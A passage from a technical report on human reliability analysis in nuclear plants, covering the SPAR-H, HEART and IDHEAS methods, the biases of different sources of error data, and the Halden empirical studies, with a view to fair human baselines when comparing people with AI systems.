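Analysts also disagree about what to assume when they have no measurements. THERP deals with small steps, such as two switches on one panel, and its users must justify any claim that the steps are independent. For SPAR-H, which deals with whole failure events, Whaley and colleagues recommend assuming independence by default. They argue that two events are dependent only if a wrong idea about the plant persists from one to the next. A crew that misreads a leak may take several wrong actions, but a new alarm or a clear instrument reading can correct the misunderstanding. In the example of the two checkers, the choice of default could change the calculated error probability 50-fold.

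Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, object to preset levels of dependence because a label such as "moderate" does not explain why two failures occur together. They instead model the causes, such as two people relying on the same bad procedure, or a first failure making the next task harder by creating stress or using up time.

In an invented example of a shared cause, a patient's record is misleading in 10% of cases. Two checkers each miss 10% of the errors in those cases and none in the rest. Each therefore misses 1% of errors overall, but both miss 0.1% (10% × 10% × 10%), ten times the figure for independent checkers. This can happen even if they never communicate. If the first misses an error, the record must be misleading, so the second has a 10% chance of missing it too. That 10% is between the figures for THERP's low and moderate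 dependence levels, but here the analyst can explain it and test it by examining the records.

The same reasoning applies to success. In Cheng and colleagues' case study, operators open relief valves by hand after a plant loses power. If they follow the procedure correctly at first, the model lowers their estimated chance of failing to operate the valves, because early success is evidence that conditions are good. Under the NRC's IDHEAS-DEP guidance, analysts similarly represent dependence as a change in the conditions of the later task.

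Analysts also have to account for dependence when they estimate recovery, the chance that someone catches and corrects an error. If a supervisor would catch 90% of a crew's errors, her check divides the crew's error probability by ten only if her mistakes are independent of theirs. Under high dependence she would miss 55% of the errors, so her check would reduce the probability by less than half.

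### HEART and IDHEAS-ECA

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) dates from the 1980s and was not specific to nuclear plants. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, describe how it works. The analyst picks one of nine generic task types, each with a nominal error probability, and then looks through a list of 38 error-producing conditions with multipliers from 1.02 to 17. For each condition that applies, the analyst also judges how far it applies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is:

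HEP = nominal value × [(M₁ − 1) × P₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1) × P₂ + 1] × …

Each condition multiplies the nominal error probability by (M − 1) × P + 1, where M is the condition's multiplier and P is the proportion of its effect that the analyst judges to apply. For example, if the nominal value is 0.003, the analyst might adjust it for an unfamiliar situation and a shortage of time. Unfamiliarity has the largest multiplier, 17, and if a quarter of its effect applies, the factor is (16 × 0.25) + 1 = 5. A shortage of time has a multiplier of 11, and a proportion of 0.2 gives a factor of 3. The human error probability (HEP) is then 0.003 × 5 × 3 = 0.045.

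HEART allows finer distinctions than SPAR-H, which has two kinds of task and a few fixed levels for each factor, but it leaves more to the analyst's judgment. If another analyst thought half of the unfamiliarity effect applied, the adjustment would be 9 instead of 5 and the HEP would be 0.081. HEART has no multipliers for good conditions, whereas SPAR-H analysts can lower an estimate for ample time or excellent training.

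In 2022 the NRC published a newer method in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. SPAR-H puts all thinking under "diagnosis", but IDHEAS-ECA has five cognitive functions, any of which can fail:

- Detection is noticing cues or gathering information, such as hearing the alarm.
- Understanding is making sense of that information.
- Decisionmaking is choosing or adapting a plan.
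- Action execution is carrying out the plan.
- Interteam coordination is the work that separate teams must do together.

The method has 20 factors, and they do two different jobs. Three of them set the base error probability: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. If more than one of these is a problem, the analyst combines their probabilities as separate chances to fail, so 0.01 and 0.02 give 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or just under 0.03. The other 17 factors, which include noise, staffing and fatigue, have weights that increase the base value. As Baweja and colleagues report, the formula for each cognitive function is:

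HEP = base value × [1 + (W₁ − 1) + (W₂ − 1) + …] ÷ recovery factor

IDHEAS-ECA adds the increases instead of multiplying them. Its weights differ from SPAR-H's multipliers, but reusing 2, 5 and 10 shows the difference in arithmetic. They raise the base value by a factor of 1 + (2 − 1) + (5 − 1) + (10 − 1) = 15, whereas SPAR-H's product is 100. A base value of 0.01 becomes 0.15, compared with 1.0 under simple multiplication and 0.50 with SPAR-H's correction.

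The two methods also treat time differently. In SPAR-H, time is one of the eight multipliers. For diagnosis, "extra time" requires more than 30 minutes and lowers the estimate tenfold, so Whaley and colleagues warn against reading the cutoff too literally. In IDHEAS-ECA, the analyst estimates the probability that the crew needs more time than it has. If crews take 20 minutes on average to start the pump, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes and a bell-shaped spread, about 2% of them will miss a 30-minute limit even if they make no mistakes. The analyst then combines this probability with that of a cognitive failure.

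Adding the weights can give a result above 1, which is not a valid probability. Baweja and colleagues tested each function in 3,671 deliberately severe scenarios, using the three largest weights. The result exceeded 1 in about 2% of scenarios for coordination and 86% for understanding, and the highest result was nearly 48. These figures come from the appendix; the main text gives a lower range, from about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios. The researchers recommended a mathematical transformation that keeps results below 1 and preserves their order of severity.

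### Whether the factors really multiply

Analysts multiply these factors largely out of habit. Baweja and colleagues interviewed eight people who had developed or studied HRA methods, and most said they multiplied because earlier analysts had. SPAR-H's formula uses multiplication partly because THERP's users already did. Several interviewees cared more about finding the conditions that cause errors than about the exact number. They regarded a calculated probability above 1 as a sign that the task needed fixing, which is enough for improving a plant but not for deciding whether to replace the crew.

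Experiments suggest that the effects of different factors on error rates more often add than multiply. Suppose people make errors 1% of the time in a quiet, cool room, 2% in heat and 5% in noise. Heat and noise together would produce an error rate of 6% if their effects add (1% + 1% + 4%) and 10% if they multiply (1% × 2 × 5). Baweja and colleagues reviewed studies of such combinations, including heat with noise and ability with conscientiousness, and found that joint effects were very rarely larger than the sum of the separate ones. But many of the studies covered only one or two factors, so it is unclear whether effects also add for a crew in an emergency, which may face four or five. One developer also said that his team had seen data in which several factors together did more harm than their sum.

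Treating factors as independent is a separate assumption. Nearly everyone interviewed thought it was false, but they kept it because nobody had found a clear way to model the interactions. For example, good teamwork can make up for time pressure. HEART's developer mentioned evidence that noise can cancel some of the effect of lost sleep, perhaps because it keeps people awake. Fixed multipliers above 1 can't represent that, because each new problem raises the estimated error probability.

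Factors also tend to occur together, which distorts the multipliers. Suppose crews short of time make ten times as many errors, and the same crews are also stressed. A study that looks only at stress will then find a tenfold increase too. An analyst who applies both multipliers gets a 100-fold increase, but the real increase is tenfold. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) studies this problem in SPAR-H.

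These errors do not simply cancel out. Some developers told Baweja and colleagues that they preferred multiplication because it tends to give higher, more cautious estimates. Overestimating human error is cautious when a regulator is deciding whether a plant needs another safeguard, but incautious when the decision is whether to replace people with AI, because it makes the AI look better by comparison.

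Leaving out good conditions also tends to raise the estimated error probability. The developers of NARA, a version of HEART for nuclear plants, spent about two years trying to account for conditions that make people perform unusually well. They called this the John Wayne effect and gave up because they found no consistent pattern. One of them said that you cannot rely on it in a risk assessment, because "maybe John Wayne would ...". That is sensible for a plant that has to be safe with any crew, but a fair average of human performance has to include the unusually good performance, because the plant loses that too if an AI system replaces the crew.

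### What an analyst must state

To use an HEP as a human baseline, readers need to know which people and conditions it describes and how much of it comes from the analyst's choices. A usable statement for the pump crew might look like this.

| What to state | Pump example |
|---|---|
| The failure and its time limit | No backup pump running within 30 minutes |
| The exposure | Each loss of the main pumps |
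| The comparator | A full crew with the plant's present displays and procedures |
| The basis for each rating | Displays rated poor after an inspection; training left at nominal because nobody checked it |
| The method and the rule for combining factors | SPAR-H with the correction |
| Dependence and recovery | No credit for a supervisor's check |
| The purpose of the estimate | A best estimate, not a deliberately high one |
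| The effect of other reasonable choices | For diagnosis, 0.15 if the factors add and 1.0 if they multiply without correction |

An AI developer may report failures per hour of operation instead of per occasion. A system that runs for 10,000 hours without a failure may never have faced a loss of the pumps.

The 0.50 estimate for diagnosis applies to a stressed crew with a bad procedure and bad displays, so it must be compared with an AI error probability from equally bad conditions. If the plant kept the crew and replaced only the displays, two adverse factors would remain and the crew's estimated error probability would fall from 0.50 to 0.10.

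Suppose an AI system took over the diagnosis and got it wrong in 30% of realistic simulations of this emergency. It would look safer than the crew if the analyst used SPAR-H's corrected estimate of 0.50 for the crew's error probability, but twice as likely to err as the crew if the analyst added the factors and got 0.15. An analyst who reported only the 0.50 would hide that the conclusion depends on how the factors are combined.

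## Where human error data come from and how they mislead

The calculations for the pump crew began with ready-made numbers, such as a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis and a tenfold increase for bad displays. Numbers like these come from five main kinds of source, each with its own biases.

| Source | What researchers record | Exposure | Likely effect on the human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert judgment | Specialists' estimates | None | Often too high, because analysts prefer caution |
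| Full-scope training simulators | Errors by professional crews in practice emergencies | Tasks the crews attempt | Unclear, because crews expect trouble but face hard scenarios |
| Simplified simulators | Errors by students or operators at a computer | Tasks each person attempts | Usually too high if the participants are students |
| Incident reports | Failures serious enough to report | Usually missing | Too few errors, but too many accidents blamed on people |
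| Laboratory experiments | Errors in short, controlled trials | Number of trials | Usually too high |

### Expert judgment

An expert who puts an error probability at 1 in 100 may not have counted anything. Without a count of the opportunities for error, there is no confidence interval, and if a second expert says 1 in 1,000, only collecting data can settle the disagreement. Experts still supply many of the numbers in human reliability analysis (HRA). According to the NRC, a structured panel estimated the error probabilities in IDHEAS At-Power, a method for accidents that begin while a plant is running.

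An expert's choice can also look like a measurement. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* traces the pump example's multiplier of 10 for bad displays to a THERP table about workers operating valves by hand in the plant. THERP gives an error probability of 0.001 for a clearly labeled valve and 0.01 for an ambiguously labeled one. SPAR-H's developers took that tenfold difference as the effect of poor displays and controls on any action, and they use the same multiplier for diagnosis. The pump example therefore uses a figure about confusing two valves to estimate how likely a crew is to misread its alarms.

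The 1995 version of SPAR-H used a multiplier of 5 for poor displays in an old plant, 3 in a refitted plant and 2 in a new one. Using 5 instead of 10 lowers the corrected estimate for the pump crew's diagnosis from 0.50 to 0.34, although nothing about the crew has changed.

Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) note in *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants* that THERP's own data also mix measurements with many expert judgments, date from the early 1960s to the early 1980s, and come mostly from outside nuclear power.

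Where THERP had no suitable table, SPAR-H's developers used their own judgment. They had little evidence on how much illness or fatigue matters, so in 1995 they chose a cautious multiplier of 25 for an unfit operator. For poor teamwork they chose 10, reasoning that a crew that communicates badly resembles one without training or procedures. A later revision cut the teamwork multiplier to 2 for diagnosis and 5 for action. The multipliers for good conditions have no direct basis in THERP or in data, and the developers kept their effect small to avoid giving people too much credit.

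Most of these choices raise the estimated human error rate, but some lower it. For diagnosis under extreme stress, THERP gives an error probability of 0.25, while SPAR-H gives 0.05. SPAR-H's developers wanted to give operators some credit because there is very little data on people in extreme danger.

### Full-scope training simulators

A full-scope simulator reproduces a plant's whole control room, and professional crews train in it regularly. The instructors choose the malfunctions, so they know what the crew should do and how many opportunities for error it had. Two large projects collect data from this training. The NRC runs SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), and the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute runs HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction).

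SACADA and HuREX differ in what they score and who scores it (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021, *SACADA and HuREX part 2*). In SACADA, plant staff record whether the crew met each training objective and describe the conditions, such as workload. One scenario, a burst steam generator tube with a relief valve stuck open, has 14 objectives, from reporting the alarm to stopping the emergency injection of water. Staff have a reason to do this work because SACADA also supports operator training (Chang and Franklin, 2018, *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*). In HuREX, outside specialists go through videos and computer logs and score much smaller tasks, such as reading a gauge or moving to the next step of a procedure.

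The choice of unit changes the error rate. If a crew makes one mistake in a job with 14 objectives, its rate is 7%, but if analysts divide the same job into 100 small tasks, the rate is 1%. Neither figure is the chance that the crew fails at the job as a whole. If all 14 objectives are essential and each fails independently 1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.99¹⁴ = 13%

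An AI system that failed in 5% of whole emergencies would look worse than this crew if compared with the 1% figure, but the fair comparison is with the 13% figure, which makes the AI look better.

Simulator samples are often small. *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024) describes a SACADA scenario that 14 crews completed. No procedure called for checking the cooling pump, and one crew failed to notice that it had stopped. The observed failure rate is 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 34%.

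Analysts can get larger samples by pooling similar situations, but SACADA's categories allow between 60,000 and 3 million combinations of conditions for each type of mental task. Some analysts use statistical tests to decide which situations are similar enough to pool. Others use expert judgment, so even an error rate calculated from counted failures can depend on opinion.

HuREX has far more data. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) lists 189 errors in 31,962 attempts. The average error rate is 0.6%, but rates vary enormously between tasks. The crews worked mostly in digital control rooms, though the data on giving instructions and following procedures come from older analog ones.

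| Task | Attempts | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare readings | 6,930 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Check an indicator | 9,572 | 19 | 0.2% |
| Operate a simple control, such as closing a valve | 2,762 | 37 | 1.3% |
| Control a changing process, such as cooling the reactor | 556 | 29 | 5.2% |
| Tell a colleague to operate equipment | 830 | 53 | 6.4% |
| Diagnose the problem | 12 | 0 | 0% |

Crews did far more checking and comparing than anything else, so the 0.6% mainly describes those easy tasks. It would be a poor baseline for an AI system that took over diagnosis, and the 12 diagnoses are too few to provide a better one. Even if crews got one diagnosis in five wrong, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no errors in 12.

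Simulator training probably makes people look better than they are in some ways. The crew expects something to break, knows instructors are watching, and is in no danger. In a real plant, operators may watch quiet panels for months, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Staff who score their own colleagues may also let small mistakes pass.

Other features make people look worse. Instructors choose difficult scenarios, often with several malfunctions in a row, and HuREX counts an error even if the operator soon corrects it. Nobody knows the net effect. Chang reports that early comparisons of simulator data with other sources, such as maintenance records, found differences too large to neglect, and that explaining them would take more analysis.

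### Students and professional operators

Full-scope simulators are expensive and professional crews are busy, so Idaho National Laboratory (INL) started the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP). Its researchers record the errors students make on simpler simulators, and test professional operators on the same simulators to see how the two groups differ. INL intends the results to supplement data from full-scope simulators.

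In the first experiment, Park and colleagues tested 20 operators from Korean nuclear plants, all but one with a current license, and 20 nuclear engineering students. The simulator was the Rancor Microworld, a simplified plant that one person runs on a laptop. Students had about three hours of training and operators about two. Each person then completed six scenarios in random order. Three were normal operations, such as starting the reactor, and three were faults or emergencies. The researchers filmed the sessions and counted errors by HuREX's rules. INL later reported a similar comparison on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which has more complicated systems and procedures.

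| Simulator | Students | Professional operators |
|---|---|---|
| Rancor Microworld | 78 errors in 8,307 attempts (0.94%) | 54 in 8,368 (0.65%) |
| Compact Nuclear Simulator | 86 in 9,048 (0.95%) | 28 in 9,360 (0.30%) |

Students made errors about 1.5 times as often as operators on the simple simulator and 3.2 times as often on the more complicated one, so no single correction can turn student error rates into operator error rates. A researcher who tested only students on the complicated simulator and divided their rate by 1.5 would estimate that operators fail about 0.65% of the time, more than double their actual rate.

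The simulator can affect error rates more than the person using it does. When operators had to control a changing process, they made 15 errors in 43 attempts on Rancor (35%) and 1 in 128 on the Compact Nuclear Simulator (0.8%). The rate for crews on full-scope simulators was 5.2%. The 43 attempts on Rancor were 0.5% of everything operators did there but accounted for more than a quarter of their errors.

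The type of error also differed. Full-scope crews mostly omitted actions, while people using Rancor mostly took wrong ones. Many of the Rancor errors were rule violations, such as moving to the next step before the reactor had reached the required level. Participants may have been more willing to rush on a laptop than in a control room.

Thousands of attempts also make the comparison look more certain than it is. If every attempt on Rancor were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this wide between students and operators only about 3% of the time. But the attempts came from 40 people, so a few careless participants could account for much of the difference.

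### Incident reports and hindsight bias

Incident reports describe people working under real pressure, which no simulator can fully imitate. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of human errors in nuclear power plant event reports*, classified the human errors in 190 such reports. Such studies can show which errors recur, but they can't give an error rate because nobody files a report when a job goes well.

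Suppose a group of plants reports that workers left a valve in the wrong position 12 times in a year. If workers set such valves 5,000 times a year, the reported error rate is 0.24%, and if they set them 50,000 times, it is 0.024%. In either case, the real rate is probably higher, because workers seldom report a mistake that a colleague fixed a minute later. If they report only a quarter of the errors, the real rate is four times the reported one.

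Incident reports can also exaggerate the human role in accidents, because investigators already know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). His participants read the same account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%.

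Knowing the outcome also changes how experts judge each other's work. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anesthesiologists to review cases in which patients were harmed. Some reviewers read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with everything else the same. The share who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when a temporary injury was rewritten as permanent.

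An accident investigator who works backward can nearly always find a decision that, if made differently, would have prevented the accident. Operators may have made the same decision on many other days without harm, but those days produce no report. The decision then enters the records as an error, even if most competent people would have made it with the information available at the time.

Knowing how a case turned out can bias a reviewer's comparison of people with AI. If reviewers find doctors' mistakes by reading the files of injured patients, but grade an AI system on test cases without knowing what happened to the patients, they will probably judge the doctors more harshly. A fairer review would include cases with good and bad outcomes, hide the outcomes from the reviewers, and show only what the doctor or the AI knew when making the decision.

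### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Officials and companies have often promoted automated driving by saying that human error causes 94% of road crashes. The number comes from a US government survey. In *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), Santokh Singh analyzed 5,470 crashes that investigators had examined between 2005 and 2007.

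For each crash, the investigators identified the event that made it unavoidable, such as a car drifting across the center line. They then chose one "critical reason" for that event. They assigned the critical reason to a driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2%, and to the road or weather in 2%. They could not determine the reason in the remaining 2%.

The critical reason is often the last failure in a chain. Singh warned readers not to treat it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. Suppose a driver with worn tires enters a badly marked bend too fast in the rain and slides off the road. An investigator might record speed as the critical reason. Better tires or a warning sign might also have prevented the crash, but it is counted only among the 94% of crashes in which the critical reason was assigned to the driver.

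The figure also isn't an error rate, because its denominator is crashes instead of miles or decisions. It can rise even when driving becomes safer. Suppose investigators attribute 80 of 100 crashes to drivers and 20 to vehicle faults. If better brakes prevent 15 of the vehicle-fault crashes, the share attributed to drivers rises from 80% to 94% (80 of 85), even though drivers are no worse than before. The same problem affects the statement in the Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* (2026) that human error plays a role in over half of major incidents. That share may be a good reason to study human error, but it does not measure how often people fail.

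The survey also doesn't show that automation would prevent 94% of crashes. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) used data from the same survey to estimate that automated cars' better perception and freedom from problems such as drunkenness and sleepiness would prevent only about a third. Many of the other crashes involved choices such as driving too fast for the conditions, which an automated car would avoid only if its designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

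Automated cars can also make mistakes that people would not. If they prevented 94 of every 100 crashes but caused 30 new ones, there would be 36 crashes, and if they caused 100 new ones, there would be 106. A survey of human crashes cannot show how many new ones automated cars would cause, and it leaves out the times when a driver prevented a crash that an automated car might not have.

### Laboratory experiments

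In an experiment, psychologists know exactly how many trials they ran, and they can change one condition while keeping the rest the same. Experiments are therefore good at showing whether something like noise or lost sleep causes errors. The error rates they produce are usually higher than those of skilled workers, because participants are often new to the task and, as Swain warned, experimenters make tasks hard enough to produce plenty of errors. But volunteers are rested and safe, and may work for only an hour, so an experiment can miss the effects of fear or a long night shift.

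Analysts therefore often borrow the size of an effect instead of the error rate, which requires an assumption about how the effect carries over. Suppose lost sleep raises errors in a laboratory from 5% to 10%, and rested operators make errors 0.1% of the time at work. The experiment fits equally well with lost sleep doubling the error rate or adding five percentage points to it. Tired operators would make errors 0.2% of the time at work if the rate doubles, but 5.1% of the time, about 25 times as often, if it rises by five points.

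### The NRC's database and newer reactors

The NRC has brought many of these sources together in IDHEAS-DATA, the database behind its IDHEAS-ECA method. In an early draft of *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) explain that the agency wanted the database because many older HRA methods had little data behind them, and the resulting uncertainty was sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of the NRC's decisions.

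The draft sorts the evidence into 27 tables. Twenty of them each cover one of IDHEAS-ECA's 20 factors. The others cover the lowest observed error rates, the combined effects of several factors, how long tasks take, dependence, recovery, and the main causes of human failure. The evidence comes from simulators, plant records, experiments, expert judgment, and other industries.

The NRC published the finished database in January 2025 as *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System* (2025), followed in July by a companion volume, *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025). An organized database makes it easier to trace a number to its source than it was with SPAR-H's multipliers. But even an accurate record of an air traffic control study does not establish that the same error rate holds in a nuclear control room. In 2024, Chang listed guidance on combining data from such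 different sources as still in development.

The difficulty is greater for new reactor designs, which rely more on automation. Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, write that IDHEAS-DATA draws mainly on simulators and other sources specific to conventional reactors. They found only eight studies from 2020 to 2025 that quantitatively analyzed human error in microreactors (very small nuclear reactors). Just one used a formal HRA method, SPAR-H, and it did not adjust the method's nominal values for the conditions.

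Radziszewski and Sakurahara estimated how much uncertainty scarce data creates. They built an artificial dataset that resembled IDHEAS-DATA and used it to calculate error probabilities with a simplified version of IDHEAS-ECA. In three examples, the 95th percentile of the error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th percentile. For conditions with fewer than three data entries, the ratio could reach 5 to 10.

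A ratio of 10 around an estimate of 1% means a range from about 0.3% to 3%. An AI system that failed 1% of the time could therefore fail anywhere from a third as often to three times as often as the people it replaced. The true uncertainty may be larger, because this calculation accounts only for the shortage of data and assumes that the existing data apply to the new design.

One INL result suggests that they may not. Some reactor startups on the Rancor simulator used automatic power control and others used manual control. Park and colleagues (2024) estimate that students were about four times as likely to make an error on tasks involving the automation. Many students stopped watching the core temperature while the automatic system raised the power. The evidence is weak because only 15 students took part in each type of startup and the result met only a loose statistical standard. The professional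 operators showed no clear difference.

Kim and colleagues say HuREX data can be used without adjustment only if the procedures and control room interface match those the crews used when the data were collected. Otherwise, the analyst has to study how the differences affect human error and adjust the estimate. A plant where an AI system ran the reactor and one operator supervised it would not meet this condition. HuREX could help describe the crew that the AI replaced, but the plant would need new data on how often the supervisor fails to notice the AI's mistakes.

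## How well predicted error rates matched real operating crews

The best test of a calculated error probability is to have analysts record it and then watch crews do the task. For decades, analysts had little evidence of this kind. In the late 1980s, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a benchmark exercise in which 15 teams from 11 countries analyzed the same two cases, routine testing and a disturbance at a running plant. Their error probabilities differed widely, even when teams used the same method. The exercise measured only whether the teams agreed, because nobody knew the true rates.

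In the 1990s, the British researcher Barry Kirwan and his colleagues asked 30 analysts to estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks with known error rates. Each analyst used THERP, HEART or a third method, JHEDI. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the known rate, and 38% were within a factor of three. That may be good enough to pick out the riskiest tasks, but it is imprecise for a human baseline. If an estimate of 1 in 100 is right to within a factor of ten, the real rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000.

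### The International HRA Empirical Study

Between 2007 and 2011, organizations from ten countries ran a larger test at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The NRC's final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), describes how 14 crews of licensed operators from one nuclear plant responded to emergencies in a full-scope simulator. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely crews were to fail at each required action. One team used two methods, so there were 14 sets of predictions.

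The comparison was blind. The crews did not know which accidents they would face, the staff who scored them had not seen the predictions, and the experts who reviewed the predictions had not seen the crews' results.

Every crew faced two accidents, each in an easy and a complex version. In the first accident, a tube broke inside a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of clean water. The crew had to work out which of the plant's three generators was leaking and isolate it. In the complex version, a steam pipe broke at the same time, and the crew lost the radiation readings that normally reveal such a leak.

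In the second accident, the steam generators lost their water supply. The crew had to start "bleed and feed", which cools the reactor by pumping water in and releasing it through relief valves, before the generators boiled dry. The written procedure required crews to start when the level in two generators fell below 12%. In the complex version, two of the three gauges stuck above 12%, so a crew that followed this instruction literally would never have started.

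| Action | Crews that failed | Plausible error rate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the leaking generator, easy version | 1 of 14 | 1.3% to 25% |
| Isolate the leaking generator, complex version | 7 of 14 | 29% to 71% |
| Shut off a leaking valve, indicator shows "open" | 0 of 7 | 0.03% to 23% |
| Shut off a leaking valve, indicator shows "closed" | 7 of 7 | 77% to nearly 100% |
| Start bleed and feed before dryout, easy version | 0 of 10 | 0.02% to 17% |
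| Start bleed and feed before dryout, complex version | 7 of 10 | 44% to 88% |

In the easy version, all 14 crews found and isolated the leaking generator, but one missed the time limit. In the complex version, all the crews eventually isolated it, but seven missed the time limit. The operators and the task were the same, so the conditions alone caused the six additional failures.

The valve results show the same effect more clearly. At one point in the complex version, a relief valve stuck slightly open, and crews had five minutes to shut a second valve behind it. All seven crews whose indicator showed the relief valve open shut the second valve in time. For the other seven, the indicator wrongly showed the relief valve closed, and none of them shut the second valve in time. Clearer signs of the leak appeared only after the five minutes were up.

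These counts are not error rates for a working plant. The researchers made some scenarios unusually hard so that they would see failures, and they based some time limits on trainers' expectations instead of on when the plant would come to harm. The crews also had three people in the control room, fewer than at their own plant, and used computer screens instead of their usual panels. The missing operator mattered in the complex version of the second accident, because the person who normally watches the generator levels had to take on other work. Doing better than these crews would therefore not show that an AI system could do better than a full crew on familiar equipment.

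### What a few crews can show

Fourteen crews is a large sample for a simulator study but a small one for estimating a probability. The researchers therefore used Bayesian updating to work out which error rates were plausible. In this approach, an analyst starts with a prior, which describes how likely each possible error rate is before any data come in, and then revises it to fit the results. For the second accident they used the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when there is no earlier evidence to build on. It works like adding half a failure and half a success to the count, so the average of the revised estimate is:

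average error rate = (failures + 0.5) ÷ (crews + 1)

The calculation also gives a 90% range. The true rate has a 5% chance of being below this range and a 5% chance of being above it. The ranges in the table use the Jeffreys prior. The researchers chose a slightly different prior for the first accident, but *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports that this made little difference to the ranges.

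When no crew failed, the results fit a very wide range of error rates. Ten successes in ten attempts fit an error rate of 0.02% and also one of 17%, more than 800 times as high. With seven failures in ten attempts, the top of the range is only twice the bottom.

The average can mislead when nobody fails, because it then comes largely from the prior. For ten successes in ten attempts, the average is 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 4.5%, which would mean that one crew in 22 fails. The researchers ignored the averages and checked only whether each prediction fell inside the range.

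The NRC concludes that these experiments provide no strong evidence about error probabilities much below 5% to 10%. Most of the range that Whaley and colleagues expect for emergencies is lower than that, so the experiments could not check most of the estimates that analysts normally produce.

### How the predictions compared

The teams had the same detailed information about the plant, the procedures and the accidents, but their predictions for the same action differed by a factor of up to about 100 for the first accident and about 10 for the second, even without the highest and lowest predictions. The teams may have agreed more closely on the second accident because of practice, since they had discussed some of the crews' results from the first before they analyzed the second.

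Many teams underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest actions. One team used ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, and predicted a 2.5% chance that crews would fail to shut off the leaking valve when the indicator showed "closed", but all seven crews failed. Another team, which combined ASEP with THERP, predicted a 2% failure rate for isolating the generator in the complex version, where half the crews failed.

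Both teams had assumed that a crew following the right procedure had nothing left to diagnose, so they calculated only the chance of a slip in carrying out the steps. But in the simulator, crews had to keep interpreting readings and making decisions as they worked through the procedures, and many had trouble doing so. One of the two teams that used SPAR-H similarly treated most of the events as pure action and left out diagnosis, which has a nominal error probability ten times that of action.

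Other predictions were too high. All seven crews that started bleed and feed too late to prevent dryout still started it within the next 25 minutes, before the assumed point of core damage. Most teams had used THERP's dependence formulas or similar ones, which raise the predicted chance of a second failure after a first. The team that had predicted a 2.5% failure rate for the leaking valve predicted 31% here.

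That team's two mistakes with the same method went in opposite directions. ASEP's developer had said that its simplifications would generally produce cautious (high) estimates. The NRC found that no method was consistently cautious or consistently optimistic, and warned regulators against assuming that a simple method gives a safe upper limit. Because the errors go both ways, anyone comparing people with AI can't fix HRA's estimates of human error by applying the same correction to all of them.

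### Differences between crews

Most HRA methods describe a typical crew, but the crews in Halden varied widely. They moved through the procedures at different speeds, divided the work differently and sometimes took different routes to the same goal. In the complex version of the first accident, crews took about six minutes on average to lower the reactor's pressure. The fastest crew took a little over two minutes, and the slowest took more than 16, partly because it spent five minutes in a meeting about a faulty pump.

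A count of successes can also hide how a crew succeeded. Three crews started bleed and feed in time despite the stuck gauges, but only one had realized that the gauges were wrong. The other two had let the reactor pressure rise, one by starting emergency injection early and the other by mishandling a step, and high pressure was a second reason to start bleed and feed. The crew that spotted the bad gauges had more time because it had been slow at an earlier task. An expert observer gave it the lowest score, 1 out of 5, because it waited too long after finding the fault.

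As with drivers, an AI system could therefore fail less often than the average crew but more often than the better ones. In that case, a plant might gain more by training its weaker crews than by replacing all its crews.

### The US study and differences between analysts

The international study could not separate the effect of a method from the effect of the people using it, because SPAR-H was the only method with two teams. In *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) gave each of four methods to at least two teams. The nine teams visited an American plant, watched a crew train and interviewed the trainers, as they would for a real analysis. Four crews from the plant then worked through three scenarios in its simulator.

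All four crews failed the hardest task, which was to protect the seals of the main coolant pumps after they lost cooling, while also dealing with alarms from an unrelated electrical fault. Three of the four also failed to control a ruptured steam generator in time after a long and complicated accident. No crew failed to start bleed and feed, and all three crews that faced a simple tube rupture handled it.

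For most actions, the teams' predictions differed by a factor of about 10 to 30, less than in the first accident at Halden. The visits may have helped, and some of the analysts had taken part in the earlier study. The teams disagreed most about the easiest action, which was in the simple tube rupture. Every team rated it the least likely to go wrong, but their estimates of its error probability differed by a factor of about 1,000.

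Teams that used the same method, or closely related versions of it, made different choices at almost every stage.

| Choice | One team | Another team |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to count in handling the simple tube rupture | 14 | 2 |
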